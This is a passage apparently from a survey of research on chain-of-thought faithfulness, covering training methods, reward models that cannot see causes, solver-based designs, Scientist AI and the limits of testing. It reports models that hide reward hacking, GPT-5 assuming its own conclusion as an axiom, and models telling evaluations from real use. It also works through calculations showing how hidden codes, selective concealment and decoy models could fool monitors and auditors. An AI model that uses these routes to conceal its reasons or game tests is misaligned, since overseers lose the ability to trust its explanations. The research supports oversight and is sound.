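A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue from the original question to the related one, so the model had to say in advance how it would react to a cue it could not see. The model guessed, and might explain how it would react to a comment marking the right answer when the related question instead contained a professor's opinion. A model can report an influence that is in its prompt, but a question can change in countless ways, and no CoT of reasonable length can cover them all.

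Hase and Potts trained separate models for cues and for general questions and saw no transfer between the two. So a large gain on cue tests is not evidence that a model explains itself better in general.

Training helped much less with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking one option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as cues in favour of an option (22%). But training raised its g-mean on them only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on the usual cues. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the small gain, because the training and the test used the same four cues. The model reached a perfect score on the training questions, but it learned little that it could use on new ones.

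Hase and Potts connect this result with earlier findings that language models handle negation badly. The result is odd because all their questions had two options, so marking A as wrong conveys the same information as marking B as right. A model that had learned to notice what influences its answers should have been able to report both kinds of hint. It seems to have learned something narrower, closer to "say so when the prompt recommends an answer".

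### Training on one test and scoring on the others

CST's gains are all in what a simulator can predict. Sun and colleagues studied whether training on one faithfulness test transfers to tests that work differently. Their framework, FaithMATE, samples several CoTs for each question, scores them with one test, and trains the model on the results. The model learns either to imitate the highest-scoring CoT or, in the direct preference optimization (DPO) variant, to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The researchers then evaluate the trained model on every test.

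Sun and colleagues used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two sets of multiple-choice questions (OpenBookQA, on school science, and LogiQA, on logic) and six metrics. Four of the metrics edit the CoT: early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens. The fifth, CC-SHAP, was too slow to train on, so they used it only as a check. The sixth, the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues, changes the model's parameters. Because a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to train on, Sun and colleagues also scored the share of reasoning steps whose removal changes the answer.

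| Trained on | Scored on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A test that edits the CoT | The unlearning test | 40 of 48 |
| The unlearning test | Tests that leave the parameters alone, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| The unlearning test | Tests that leave the parameters alone, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| A test that edits the CoT | The other three such tests, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| A test that edits the CoT | The other three such tests, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

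If training on one test had no effect on the others, about half the cases would still improve by chance. Compared with that baseline, transfer to and from the unlearning test is strong. Transfer among the four editing tests is modest, even though they resemble each other much more than they resemble the unlearning test. Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning test as the more reliable training target.

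The improvements were small, though. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler tokens test raised the unlearning score by 0.04, more than training on any other editing test. That means four more reasoning steps in every hundred affected the answer. This gain was about 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning test directly.

Training on one faithfulness test can worsen a model's score on another. When the researchers trained on the adding-mistakes test, the paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. The adding-mistakes test rewards sensitivity to edits, while the paraphrasing test rewards stability. A model that became more sensitive to edits of any kind would therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the second, without describing its decisions any better.

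The conflict grew stronger when Sun and colleagues combined two Llama models, one trained on early answering and the other on filler tokens, by adding together the parameter changes from training. In the table, higher scores are better for the first three tests, while the ideal paraphrasing score is zero.

| Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
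|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Both combined | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

A developer who reported only the early answering test could say that faithfulness had tripled, though the paraphrasing test alone would suggest that it had got worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that reporting a gain on a single test can mislead. In a thesis that includes the study, Sun extends the point to explanations generally and doubts that any one metric is enough for every task.

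Sun and colleagues found that most of the gains shared by several editing tests came from agreement between the models' reasoning and their answers. For example, when asked for a good way to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip, even though, according to its CoT, the benefits of a spa might have little to do with health. After training, the CoT described a spa trip as rest and cited a fact supplied with the question, that rest is good for health.

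Agreement between the CoT and the answer is worth having, and on OpenBookQA accuracy rose with it. But the doctored physics calculation also agrees with its answer. If several tests reward agreement, a gain on one can carry over to the others without the CoT becoming any more accurate about its causes. Sun and colleagues say they measured how far the metrics agree under optimization, not whether the metrics are valid. They also left out cue tests, because the results depend so much on what counts as an admission, so nobody knows whether their trained models would have mentioned the professor.

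### Do the gains survive further training?

Developers will probably modify a model further after faithfulness training. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when faithfulness training is followed by reinforcement learning with a flawed reward.

Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, starts with questions on which a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the CoT didn't mention the cue. Claude 4 Sonnet takes the CoT that Llama wrote without the cue and edits it as little as possible to make it acknowledge the cue and end with the cued answer. Llama then learns to imitate the edited CoTs. The researchers used two cues for training and held out five others.

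Next came reinforcement learning on all seven cues. Whenever a question contained a cue, the reward went to the wrong answer that the cue pointed to, so the model could earn it reliably only by following the cue. The main measure was the rate of undetected reward hacks:

undetected hacks = (1 − share of cue-driven answers that admit it) × share of answers driven by the cue

For comparison, the researchers trained a second model to ignore cues and gave a third no additional training. The table gives averages for the five cues not used in training.

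| Preparation | Admissions before RL | Admissions after RL | Undetected hacks before RL | Undetected hacks after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time. Training to ignore cues turned out to be the worst preparation for reinforcement learning, because the reward taught the model to follow cues again but not to mention them. Before reinforcement learning, that model had the fewest undetected hacks.

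The rise from 43% to 94% is remarkable because the reward depended only on the answer and didn't favour admissions. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model which already talks about cues can discover the hack more easily by reasoning about it openly, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever worked. But the reward didn't punish admissions either, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a grader read the CoT and penalised them.

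Hase and Potts compared the two methods on gpt-oss-120b and found that verbalization fine-tuning raised g-mean by 5 points, while CST raised it by 27. The comparison favored CST because g-mean is based on a simulator's predictions, which CST trains for. It also left out the later reinforcement learning that verbalization fine-tuning was designed to withstand. Hase and Potts did not combine CST with training for correct answers, so there is no evidence yet on how well its larger gains would last.

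### Graders that cannot see what drove the answer

Many graders do take the explanation into account. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied reward models, which are trained to score responses as people would. A reward model is given the prompt and the response, but it cannot check whether the explanation is true.

In one of their two settings, Math Book, the prompt contains an algebra problem, a few solved problems that include it, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the other, BiasQA, the prompt contains a sentence about someone with a stated profession, which the model must complete with a pronoun, and an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers could measure how much the model used the forbidden information by removing it from the prompt.

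On Math Book, the reward model gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the solutions and lower scores to those that admitted using them. Without the instruction, admitting this didn't lower the score. The researchers then used the reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

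Their remedy is to give the grader causal evidence:

1. Run the model again on a prompt without the forbidden information.
2. If the answer changes, add a sentence to the original response in which the model appears to admit using that information.
3. Let the reward model score the response with the added sentence.

The sentence goes in whether or not the CoT had already confessed, so keeping quiet no longer avoids the penalty. Take the worked example of the programming model, where honest work earned 0.3, open cheating 1 − p and silent cheating 1 − c. If the evidence exposes silent cheating with probability d, its average reward falls to

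1 − c − d · p

With a penalty p of 0.9 and a loss c of 0.1 for staying silent, silent cheating used to earn 0.9. It now earns less than honest work if d is above two thirds, so the developer no longer has to rely on the task being too hard to do without notes.

Ferreira and colleagues used the scores to train the model with DPO. They tried adding the sentence whenever the answer changed, and adding it only when the original answer was also correct (Math Book) or stereotyped (BiasQA). The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations with the larger of their two reward models, taking the majority of 16 responses. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the forbidden information produced the correct or stereotyped answer and the CoT did not mention that the model used it.

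| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Evidence added after any change | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| Evidence added only for correct or stereotyped answers | 32.5% | 11.7% |

The evidence worked well on BiasQA and hardly at all on Math Book, probably because the reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones with or without a confession. In the terms of the worked example, p was too small, so using the solutions still increased the expected reward even when the grader had the evidence. The grader can also get a false report, because a model may by chance answer a hard problem differently on a second attempt.

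The researchers evaluated the model on BiasQA with the same kind of comparison they had used to inform the grader, so its success there is also a success on the test it was trained on. In their one check on new material, which was preliminary, they gave software questions in the same format to the models trained on Math Book. The effect of the forbidden solutions on accuracy shrank by less than three points at best, and the models' responses mentioned using them about as rarely as before.

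The method also requires knowing in advance which information to remove. That is easy when the information is a solution or a profession, but Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult when the influence is subtle.

### Selective faithfulness

The conflict in Math Book is a small example of a danger Siegel and colleagues raise. If developers optimize a faithfulness metric together with other goals, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except when human annotators would disapprove of its true reasons.

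A simple calculation with invented quantities shows how this could arise. Suppose a faithful explanation earns 1, relying on some improper reason improves the task reward by g, and a grader subtracts d if the explanation reveals that reason. The model's options are then worth:

- using the reason and admitting it: g + 1 − d
- using the reason and concealing it: g
- not using the reason: 1

When nobody objects to a reason, d is zero and admitting the reason always earns more reward than concealing it. Training therefore produces honest explanations in all the ordinary cases. Where d and g are both above 1, concealment earns the most reward. Raising the reward for faithfulness would help only if the test detects concealment. If it doesn't, a model that conceals its reason receives that reward too, so even slight disapproval of the reason makes concealment the better option.

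The resulting model would score very well on average. If improper reasons matter in 2% of test cases and the model is faithful in all the others, it scores 98%. The 2% it fails would be the cases that overseers wanted explanations for, such as discrimination or deception.

Siegel and colleagues apply the warning to their own finding that larger models give more faithful explanations. They had tested models on common-sense questions, where an accurate model's true reasons are usually also the ones that people find convincing, so faithfulness and plausibility don't conflict. They caution that scores from such tasks could systematically overestimate how faithful a model is.

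The cue experiments only partly address this. People tend to disapprove of deferring to a user or copying a leaked answer, and CST did get models to admit to it. But no grader in that training penalized the admission, and Hase and Potts describe their cues as somewhat artificial and not tied to any particular threat.

Siegel and colleagues propose studying tasks in which a model can reach the highest accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore. Math Book is close to such a task. Even before Ferreira and colleagues trained Llama, having the solutions in the prompt raised its accuracy by 18 percentage points, and only 1.6% of its responses mentioned using them.

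## Can a system be built so that its answer must come from its explanation?

The model in Math Book could use the forbidden solutions silently because it could still see them when it wrote its answer. A designer can remove that opportunity by splitting the system in two. One part reads the question x and writes an explanation e. The other part sees only e and gives the answer a:

x → e → a

The answer can then depend on the question only through the explanation. By the definitions of Jia and colleagues, such an explanation is automatically complete, because the question adds no information about the answer once the explanation is known. If the second part always gives the same answer for the same explanation, the explanation is also automatically sufficient.

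The bank from the loan example could adopt this design and go on deciding by postcode. Suppose an applicant has a low income but wants only a small loan. The first part of the bank's system reads the whole form and passes on a single field, and the second part decides from that field. The bank can cheat in two ways:

- The two parts share a code. The first part passes on the income field to mean "reject" and the loan field to mean "approve", and the second part ignores what the fields contain.
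- The first part picks a reason to suit a decision it has already made. The second part follows a sensible rule, rejecting low incomes and approving small loans. The first part shows it the low income if the applicant lives in the wrong postcode, and the small loan otherwise.

The second trick needs no code. Two applicants with identical finances get different decisions because of where they live, even though every fact the first part passes on is true and the second part reasons sensibly.

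### Selecting evidence and predicting from it

Select-then-predict models, such as L2X and the similar method INVASE, apply the split to input features. Both methods train their selector and predictor together, so the two can develop a code. In one case, L2X's selector encoded a digit in the position of a single pixel. A choice among 784 pixels can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. If the selector may pick any number of features, even ten features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections. Jethani and colleagues show that the predictor can use each selection as an index to a set of class probabilities, so a selection can encode the selector's certainty as well as a class.

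Training the predictor separately, as REAL-X does, blocks the code, but the selector can still choose a reason to suit its answer. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the selector and predictor are trained jointly with a penalty for each selected feature, the best solution omits any feature that only determines which other features matter. The postcode is such a feature in the bank's second trick. Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch of an image and found that separate training doesn't prevent this omission when the explanation has to be short.

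### Writing the reasoning as a program

A program has a fixed meaning, so a model has less room to hide a private code in it. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate each question into a program with explanatory comments. A solver, ordinary software such as a Python interpreter, then ran the program to get the answer. For a question about three parked cars and two more that arrive, the program stores both numbers and adds them.

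With OpenAI's Codex model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 63.3% with an ordinary CoT to 72.3% when Codex wrote a program and a solver ran it. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%, partly because Codex made syntax errors in a logic language it had rarely seen. Without the solver, when Codex had to work out the answer from its own program, accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 50.8 percentage points. Codex evidently could not do these sums reliably itself, so it had little opportunity to write a program to fit an answer it already knew. Today's models can do such sums easily, so they have more opportunity to do this.

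The solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the program. One of the questions is whether a pear would sink in water. The model supplies the two densities, and the solver compares them. If the model had already chosen "yes", it could give the pear a density of 1.2 grams per cubic centimetre, and the solver would return "yes". Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage is still opaque.

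The guarantee doesn't cover the comments either, because the solver skips them. Removing them made little difference to accuracy on three of four datasets. A reader who relies on the comments to understand the program therefore has no more assurance than an ordinary CoT would give.

Later systems kept this structure. *Logic-LM* (2023) translates problems into formal logic, and its stated guarantee of faithfulness holds only if the translation is correct. *SymbolLKG* (2026) adds a repair loop, in which the model revises its code in response to error messages until the code runs or the time limit is reached. This loop applies optimization pressure to the translation by favouring code that runs, but the solver's error messages cannot reveal that a valid formula misstates the question.

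*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models exploit this gap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate 303 English logic problems into Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof, and prove them. The model also writes the axioms, the statements a proof may take for granted, so it could assume the conclusion.

The researchers found no systematic cheating when the models translated and proved in a single pass. When the models could choose their answer freely, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct, and they usually reported failure if they could not find a proof. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough raised the share of errors due to unfaithful translation from 16% to 35%, but that comparison is based on only 29 cases.

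The researchers then split the task into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms, then had to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of the added axioms were the conclusion itself. It tended to add axioms after failed attempts. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage.

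In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that one reading of the premise would make the theorem trivial, then used that reading, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula. Comparing the two stages, which catches GPT-5's additions, could not catch this translation because nothing changed between them. The language model that judged the translations also missed it.

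A language model that reports a solver's result to the user can also misstate it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) points out that a solver's certificate covers neither the translation nor the model's final wording, though a system can avoid the wording problem by reporting the solver's verdict directly.

### Having another model derive the answer

Many explanations can't be written as programs. For these, a designer can replace the solver with a second language model:

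1. The first model writes an explanation without stating the answer.
2. A separate model paraphrases it.
3. A third model, trained independently of the first, reads only the paraphrase and answers.
4. The system returns the third model's answer.

When the user gets the third model's answer, that answer has to come from the paraphrase or from what the third model already knows. If the system instead returned the first model's answer and used the third model only as a check, agreement between the two would not show that the first model had used the explanation. Jia and colleagues make this point about their own measures that use a second model.

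Training the models independently makes it hard for them to develop a private code, and paraphrasing removes signals hidden in word choice. But paraphrasing may not remove signals hidden in the choice or order of facts. Five facts can be ordered in 120 ways, enough to encode 6.9 bits, and the answer to a four-option question takes only 2 bits. The paraphrasing model should therefore also shuffle the facts wherever their order doesn't affect the argument.

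The third model's own knowledge is harder to deal with. The model must be given the question, and a capable model may then not need the explanation, as happened with the exam questions in *Reasoning that Travels*. A designer can measure this by withholding the explanation. If the third model is right 85% of the time without it and 88% with it, the explanation contributes to few of the answers.

This design also allows the bank's second trick. The doctored physics calculation would survive paraphrasing and still lead the third model to the professor's answer. If developers rewarded the first model whenever the third model gave the desired answer, training would favour arguments that produce that answer in the third model, regardless of how the first model reached its conclusion.

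### Weakening the direct path during training

With a strict split, the answering part can't go back to the question for a detail that the explanation left out. Jia and colleagues instead keep a single model that can read everything, and train it to rely more on its CoT.

After the model receives its rewards, reinforcement learning recomputes each attempt and adjusts the model's parameters. The researchers tried four changes to this step alone. The rewards stayed the same, and no grader read the CoT. The table includes each change's effect on how open the model was about cheating in the code-repair experiment described below.

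| Method | Change to the training update | Cheating visible in the CoT | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer cannot read the prompt during the recomputation | much more often | memory and computation grow with the square of the text's length |
| Gradient mask | The answer reads the prompt, but training does not reinforce that connection | almost never | same as above |
| CoT gradient | Only the computations at CoT tokens directly change the parameters | most consistently | moderate extra computation |
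| FACT | Training distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt | much more often | an extra step to find the distortion |

The update mask works on attention, the mechanism by which a model reads earlier tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(z), where z is a score for the pair. Setting z to −∞ for every pair of an answer token and a prompt token makes the weight zero. FACT adds a small distortion

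δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

to the representation of the prompt, which pushes it in the direction that harms the model's performance most. The prompt becomes a less reliable source, so the model has more reason to use the CoT.

None of these methods is a strict split. Even under the update mask, the answer depends on the model's internal activations at the CoT tokens as well as on the words there. The model computed those activations with access to the prompt, so they can carry information that isn't in the text.

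In the first experiment, arithmetic problems came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often. The CoT gradient also made the model substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong, but overall accuracy for most methods levelled off near 75%, which a model can reach by copying the guess.

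A mention here means only that the CoT contains the guessed number. A calculation doctored to end in that number would count, and so would an honest calculation whenever the professor was right. The researchers therefore also changed the number, either in the prompt or in the CoT, and measured how far each change shifted the answer:

(shift from CoT − shift from prompt) / (shift from CoT + shift from prompt)

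Shifts of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.5. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training, meaning the answer depended more on the prompt. With the CoT gradient and the two masks, it stayed around zero or above. FACT's results were less uniform. These scores are better evidence that the answers had come to depend on the written number, but they don't show that the CoT accurately reported where the number came from.

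In the code-repair experiment, models had to fix faulty programs and earned reward for passing visible tests. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all of them by writing the expected outputs into a lookup table, and its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, the CoT described empty lists and other generic bugs while the program contained the table. With three of the four methods, the CoT usually contained the table as well. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

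The methods therefore made the cheating more visible without reducing it. The practical gain is modest here, since anyone who reads the finished program can see the table. It would be larger for a task where the output doesn't reveal the cheating.

The mathematics experiment is the best evidence that the effect carries over to new situations. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They could compare only ordinary training and the CoT gradient, because the masks required too much computation. The masks rule out the usual shortcut for computing attention, so an attempt at the experiment's 10,000-token limit requires a table of 100 million scores for each of the model's many attention units.

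The CoT gradient did not lower accuracy on problems without hints, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. Under ordinary training, CoTs became less and less likely to mention the hints their answers followed. With the CoT gradient, the rate of explicit mentions held steady and the rate of implicit mentions settled at around 90%.

The gradient measures also improved in all three experiments, but this is weaker evidence because the training directly changed something close to what they measure.

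In the worked example of the programming model, these methods are meant to raise c, which is how much the model loses by leaving the plan out of the CoT. If they succeed, penalizing stated plans would be less likely to teach the model to omit them. Jia and colleagues did not test this, because nothing in their rewards discouraged the models from mentioning a hint or a lookup table.

### Scientist AI

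The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed a far more ambitious system, whose predictions would come from explicit hypotheses about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it Scientist AI. One component, the world model, generates causal theories in ordinary or formal language. The other, the inference machine, answers questions. In principle, the probability of an answer Y to a question X is an average over all theories T:

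P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | data)

A theory gets more weight if it is short and fits the data well. Suppose two theories about a new drug remain. One has a weight of 0.75 and implies a 2% chance of serious harm, and the other has a weight of 0.25 and implies 40%. The system should then report an 11.5% chance of serious harm (0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.40).

No computer can list every theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the average. It learns partly from artificial examples drawn from the theories, and more training should bring it closer to the correct value. But the network can answer a question without going back to the theories. According to the proposal, such direct answers will generally remain uninterpretable, although users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations. Training ties the network's answers to the theories, but nothing forces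 those answers to follow from them the way a program's output follows from its code.

An outsider could test this tie by recalculating the prediction. If the network reported a 5% risk for the drug, anyone with the two theories and their weights could work out 11.5% and see that the two figures didn't match.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer form of the proposal, in which the hypotheses can be used to produce the answer. A Predictor answers either directly or with the help of an Explainer. The Explainer proposes relevant statements, the Predictor judges how likely they are to be true, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over the possibilities. When the data record that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must also propose the claim itself as a separate statement. This is meant to stop the system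 from merely predicting what people would say.

This connection is closer but still isn't a strict split, because the same network evaluates the statements and draws the conclusion, and it has access to the question throughout. Bengio and colleagues argue that a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion would make the network's probabilities inconsistent, and that training penalises such inconsistency. They concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so their safety argument doesn't require every explanation to be faithful. It relies on the claims that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training doesn't directly reward becoming one. The paper is theoretical, so there are no results yet on how closely a trained Predictor would follow its stated reasons.

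Re-derivation would reveal much less if the hypothesis generator were under optimization pressure. If developers favoured versions of the world model whose theories users found reassuring, the generator might stop proposing the theory that predicts a 40% risk. The remaining theory would then get all the weight. The inference machine, trained on examples from that theory, would report a 2% risk, and an outsider who repeated the calculation would also get 2%. The test would miss the error because it checks only the step from hypotheses to prediction, and the error occurred when the hypotheses were generated.

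The proposal is designed to avoid such pressure. Its generator learns from a fixed set of data and gets no reward for how users react. But the 2025 design also uses the inference machine to estimate how well each theory fits the data, so theories that the network handles badly lose weight. This is partly benign, since it explains why a system with limited computing power would use chemistry instead of quantum physics to predict how large molecules behave. But it also means the two components adapt to each other, as the selector and predictor in L2X did, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent systems.

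The generator can also miss a theory by accident, because it learns only from the theories it tries. The 2025 proposal would reduce this risk by giving the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate. An auditor could also train a second generator separately on the same data. If the second generator proposed the 40% theory and gave it a substantial weight, the auditor would know that the first list was incomplete, even though every prediction derived from that list was correct.

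## What can a tester still detect when the test is known in advance?

The bank's engineer could write a rule for blank incomes because only auditors leave that field blank. If the auditors had sent forms that looked exactly like real ones, the rule would not have triggered, even if the engineer knew that an audit was coming. How much a test can reveal about a prepared model depends largely on how closely its inputs resemble real ones.

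### From test results to real use

The total variation distance measures how much two sources of inputs differ, such as tests and real use. For any set of inputs, such as all forms with a blank income, a test input and a real input each have some chance of belonging to the set. The distance is the largest difference between those two chances across all sets. It is 0 if test and real inputs follow the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap.

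Now let the set be all the inputs on which a model misbehaves. By definition, the two chances differ by at most the distance, so

rate in use ≤ rate in tests + distance

The bound also holds for a model that misbehaves on each input with some probability. The gap between its rates of misbehavior in use and in tests is widest when it always misbehaves on inputs that are more common in use and never on the others, so the worst case is again a fixed set of inputs.

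Suppose auditors see misbehaviour in 1% of tests and the distance is 0.05. The rate in use is then at most 6%, and it can come close. For example, if 5% of real applicants write in a language the auditors never use, and the model mistreats all of them and 1% of everyone else, the overall rate is 5.95%. When the distance is near 1, as when the auditors' forms leave income blank and real forms never do, the bound allows any rate.

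The input has to include everything the system can react to, such as the account that sent the form or the time of day. If auditors use their own connection to the bank's computer, the distance is 1 even when they send perfect copies of real forms. A system that remembers earlier requests can react to a suspicious series of them, so the bound applies only to whole histories of requests.

Nobody can calculate the distance between tests and real inputs for inputs as varied as chatbot conversations, but a detector can show that it is large. The share of tests a detector flags, minus the share of real inputs it flags, can never exceed the distance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It flagged at least 98.9% of the records in each of six groups of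 standard evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The distance was therefore at least 0.93, so good results on those evaluations can't by themselves guarantee anything about real use.

The same researchers built more realistic tests by replaying real conversations up to one of the user's messages and having a model write a new reply. GPT-5.2 flagged 5.12% of these replays, about the same rate as for real conversations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the distance is small, because a better detector might find a difference that GPT-5.2 missed.

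Replays are harder to make when a model runs programs and changes files, because running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the test model's actions. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original conversation, the code, records of past results and read-only access to network services.

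### Tests that compare two inputs

Most faithfulness tests compare the model's output for an original input with its output for a perturbed companion, so the bound has to cover both inputs. Taking the original from real use doesn't help if the companion is recognizable as a test input. Companions often are, as Slack and colleagues showed for LIME and SHAP.

Suppose the bank runs its real model on most forms and a harmless decoy on any form it takes for a test. It doesn't want to change many real decisions, so the decoy handles at most a share s of real forms. If the companions are at distance d from real forms, the decoy handles at most s + d of them. It also handles at most s of the originals, which are real. The share of pairs in which the real model answers both forms is therefore at least

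1 − 2s − d

With s = 0.01 and d = 0.05, at least 93% of the comparisons concern the real model. With d near 1, it may be that none do. The calculation assumes that the bank treats each form separately. Two nearly identical forms that arrive within a minute of each other can reveal the test, even if each looks ordinary by itself. An auditor should therefore send them at different times and from different accounts.

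Tests that edit a written chain of thought have the same weakness. Inserted mistakes and rows of dots don't look like the model's own reasoning, so a model could learn to treat them differently.

### How many tests are enough?

As in the search for leaked CoTs, the chance that n random tests all miss a problem with rate r is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is about e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. After n clean tests, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

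rate in tests ≤ 3/n

For the rate in use, the tester has to add the distance:

| Distance from real inputs | Clean tests | Upper limit on the rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 300 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 5.1% |
| 0.05 | 3,000,000 | 5.0001% |

Once 3/n is well below the distance, the tester gains almost nothing from more tests of the same kind and would do better to make the tests more realistic.

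The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Some of the graders that Williams and colleagues used to find deceptive behaviour rely on the model's chain of thought, so obfuscated reasoning would make their count of clean tests less reliable.

Because the bound limits an absolute difference, it is of little use for rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues tracked several habits, including calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. From their replays, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, yet a distance of only 0.001 would allow an error three times as large. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay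 software and the real product, which they consider fixable.

The replays were better than OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Replays are still likely to miss very rare failures. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million perfectly realistic replays have less than a 10% chance of including one.

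### Lies that a single source cannot expose

Some audits fail no matter how many questions the auditor asks. In *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), Le Merrer and Trédan compare a company that explains its decisions over the internet to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes. The company makes a discriminatory decision about a customer, then finds a second classifier that ignores the forbidden features but reaches the same decision for this customer, and explains the second classifier instead.

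For any customer, there is always a classifier that ignores the forbidden features and reaches the same decision as the company. For yes-or-no decisions, half of all classifiers that ignore those features do. A company that used the features can base its explanation on one of these classifiers instead. The explanation fits the customer's data and the decision, so the customer has nothing to object to. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that a customer can never detect the lie from a single explanation by a remote provider.

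The proof covers a customer who sees a single explanation and can't test the stated rule on anyone else. If the bouncer says he turned the customer away for wearing white shoes, another guest who gets in wearing white shoes is evidence against him. Le Merrer and Trédan look for two people who are identical in every permitted feature but get different decisions. They prove that every classifier using the forbidden features produces at least one such pair.

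A tester may have to try many pairs of profiles to find a contradiction. The researchers trained neural networks on the German Credit data and swapped four sensitive features between real profiles: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreign worker. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. At those rates, a tester would need about 106 random pairs for the first kind of swap and 1,700 for the second to have a 99% chance of finding a contradiction. The researchers report higher figures, 160 and 2,555. Filling in random values for a single feature produced contradictions more often, in 8.09% of cases, but the researchers warn that a provider might recognize such profiles as artificial. The provider could also block anyone who sends too many requests.

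European law requires large platforms to give auditors access, which they often provide through a special interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor whose only information comes from this interface can't detect any manipulation that makes the answers meet the fairness threshold. The platform can run a fair model for auditors and a discriminatory one for everybody else. The proof assumes that the platform knows the auditor's questions and the fairness measure.

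The remedy is a second source that the platform doesn't control, such as decisions collected from ordinary users. This source can be imperfect. The records may lack the user's gender, for example, so the auditor has to guess it from the first name. In an experiment on census data, such guesses were right 94.2% of the time. An honest platform would then seem to contradict itself in 5.8% of checks, or about 7 times in 127. If it falsified a tenth of its answers, the share of mismatches would be

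0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.058 = 14.6%

or about 19 in 127. In the experiment, 127 such checks within a budget of 750 queries gave the auditor a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

The auditor must not rely on the platform to say how accurate the guesses are. If the platform persuaded the auditor that first names gave the right gender only 85% of the time, 19 mismatches in 127 would look normal.

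### Substitute models

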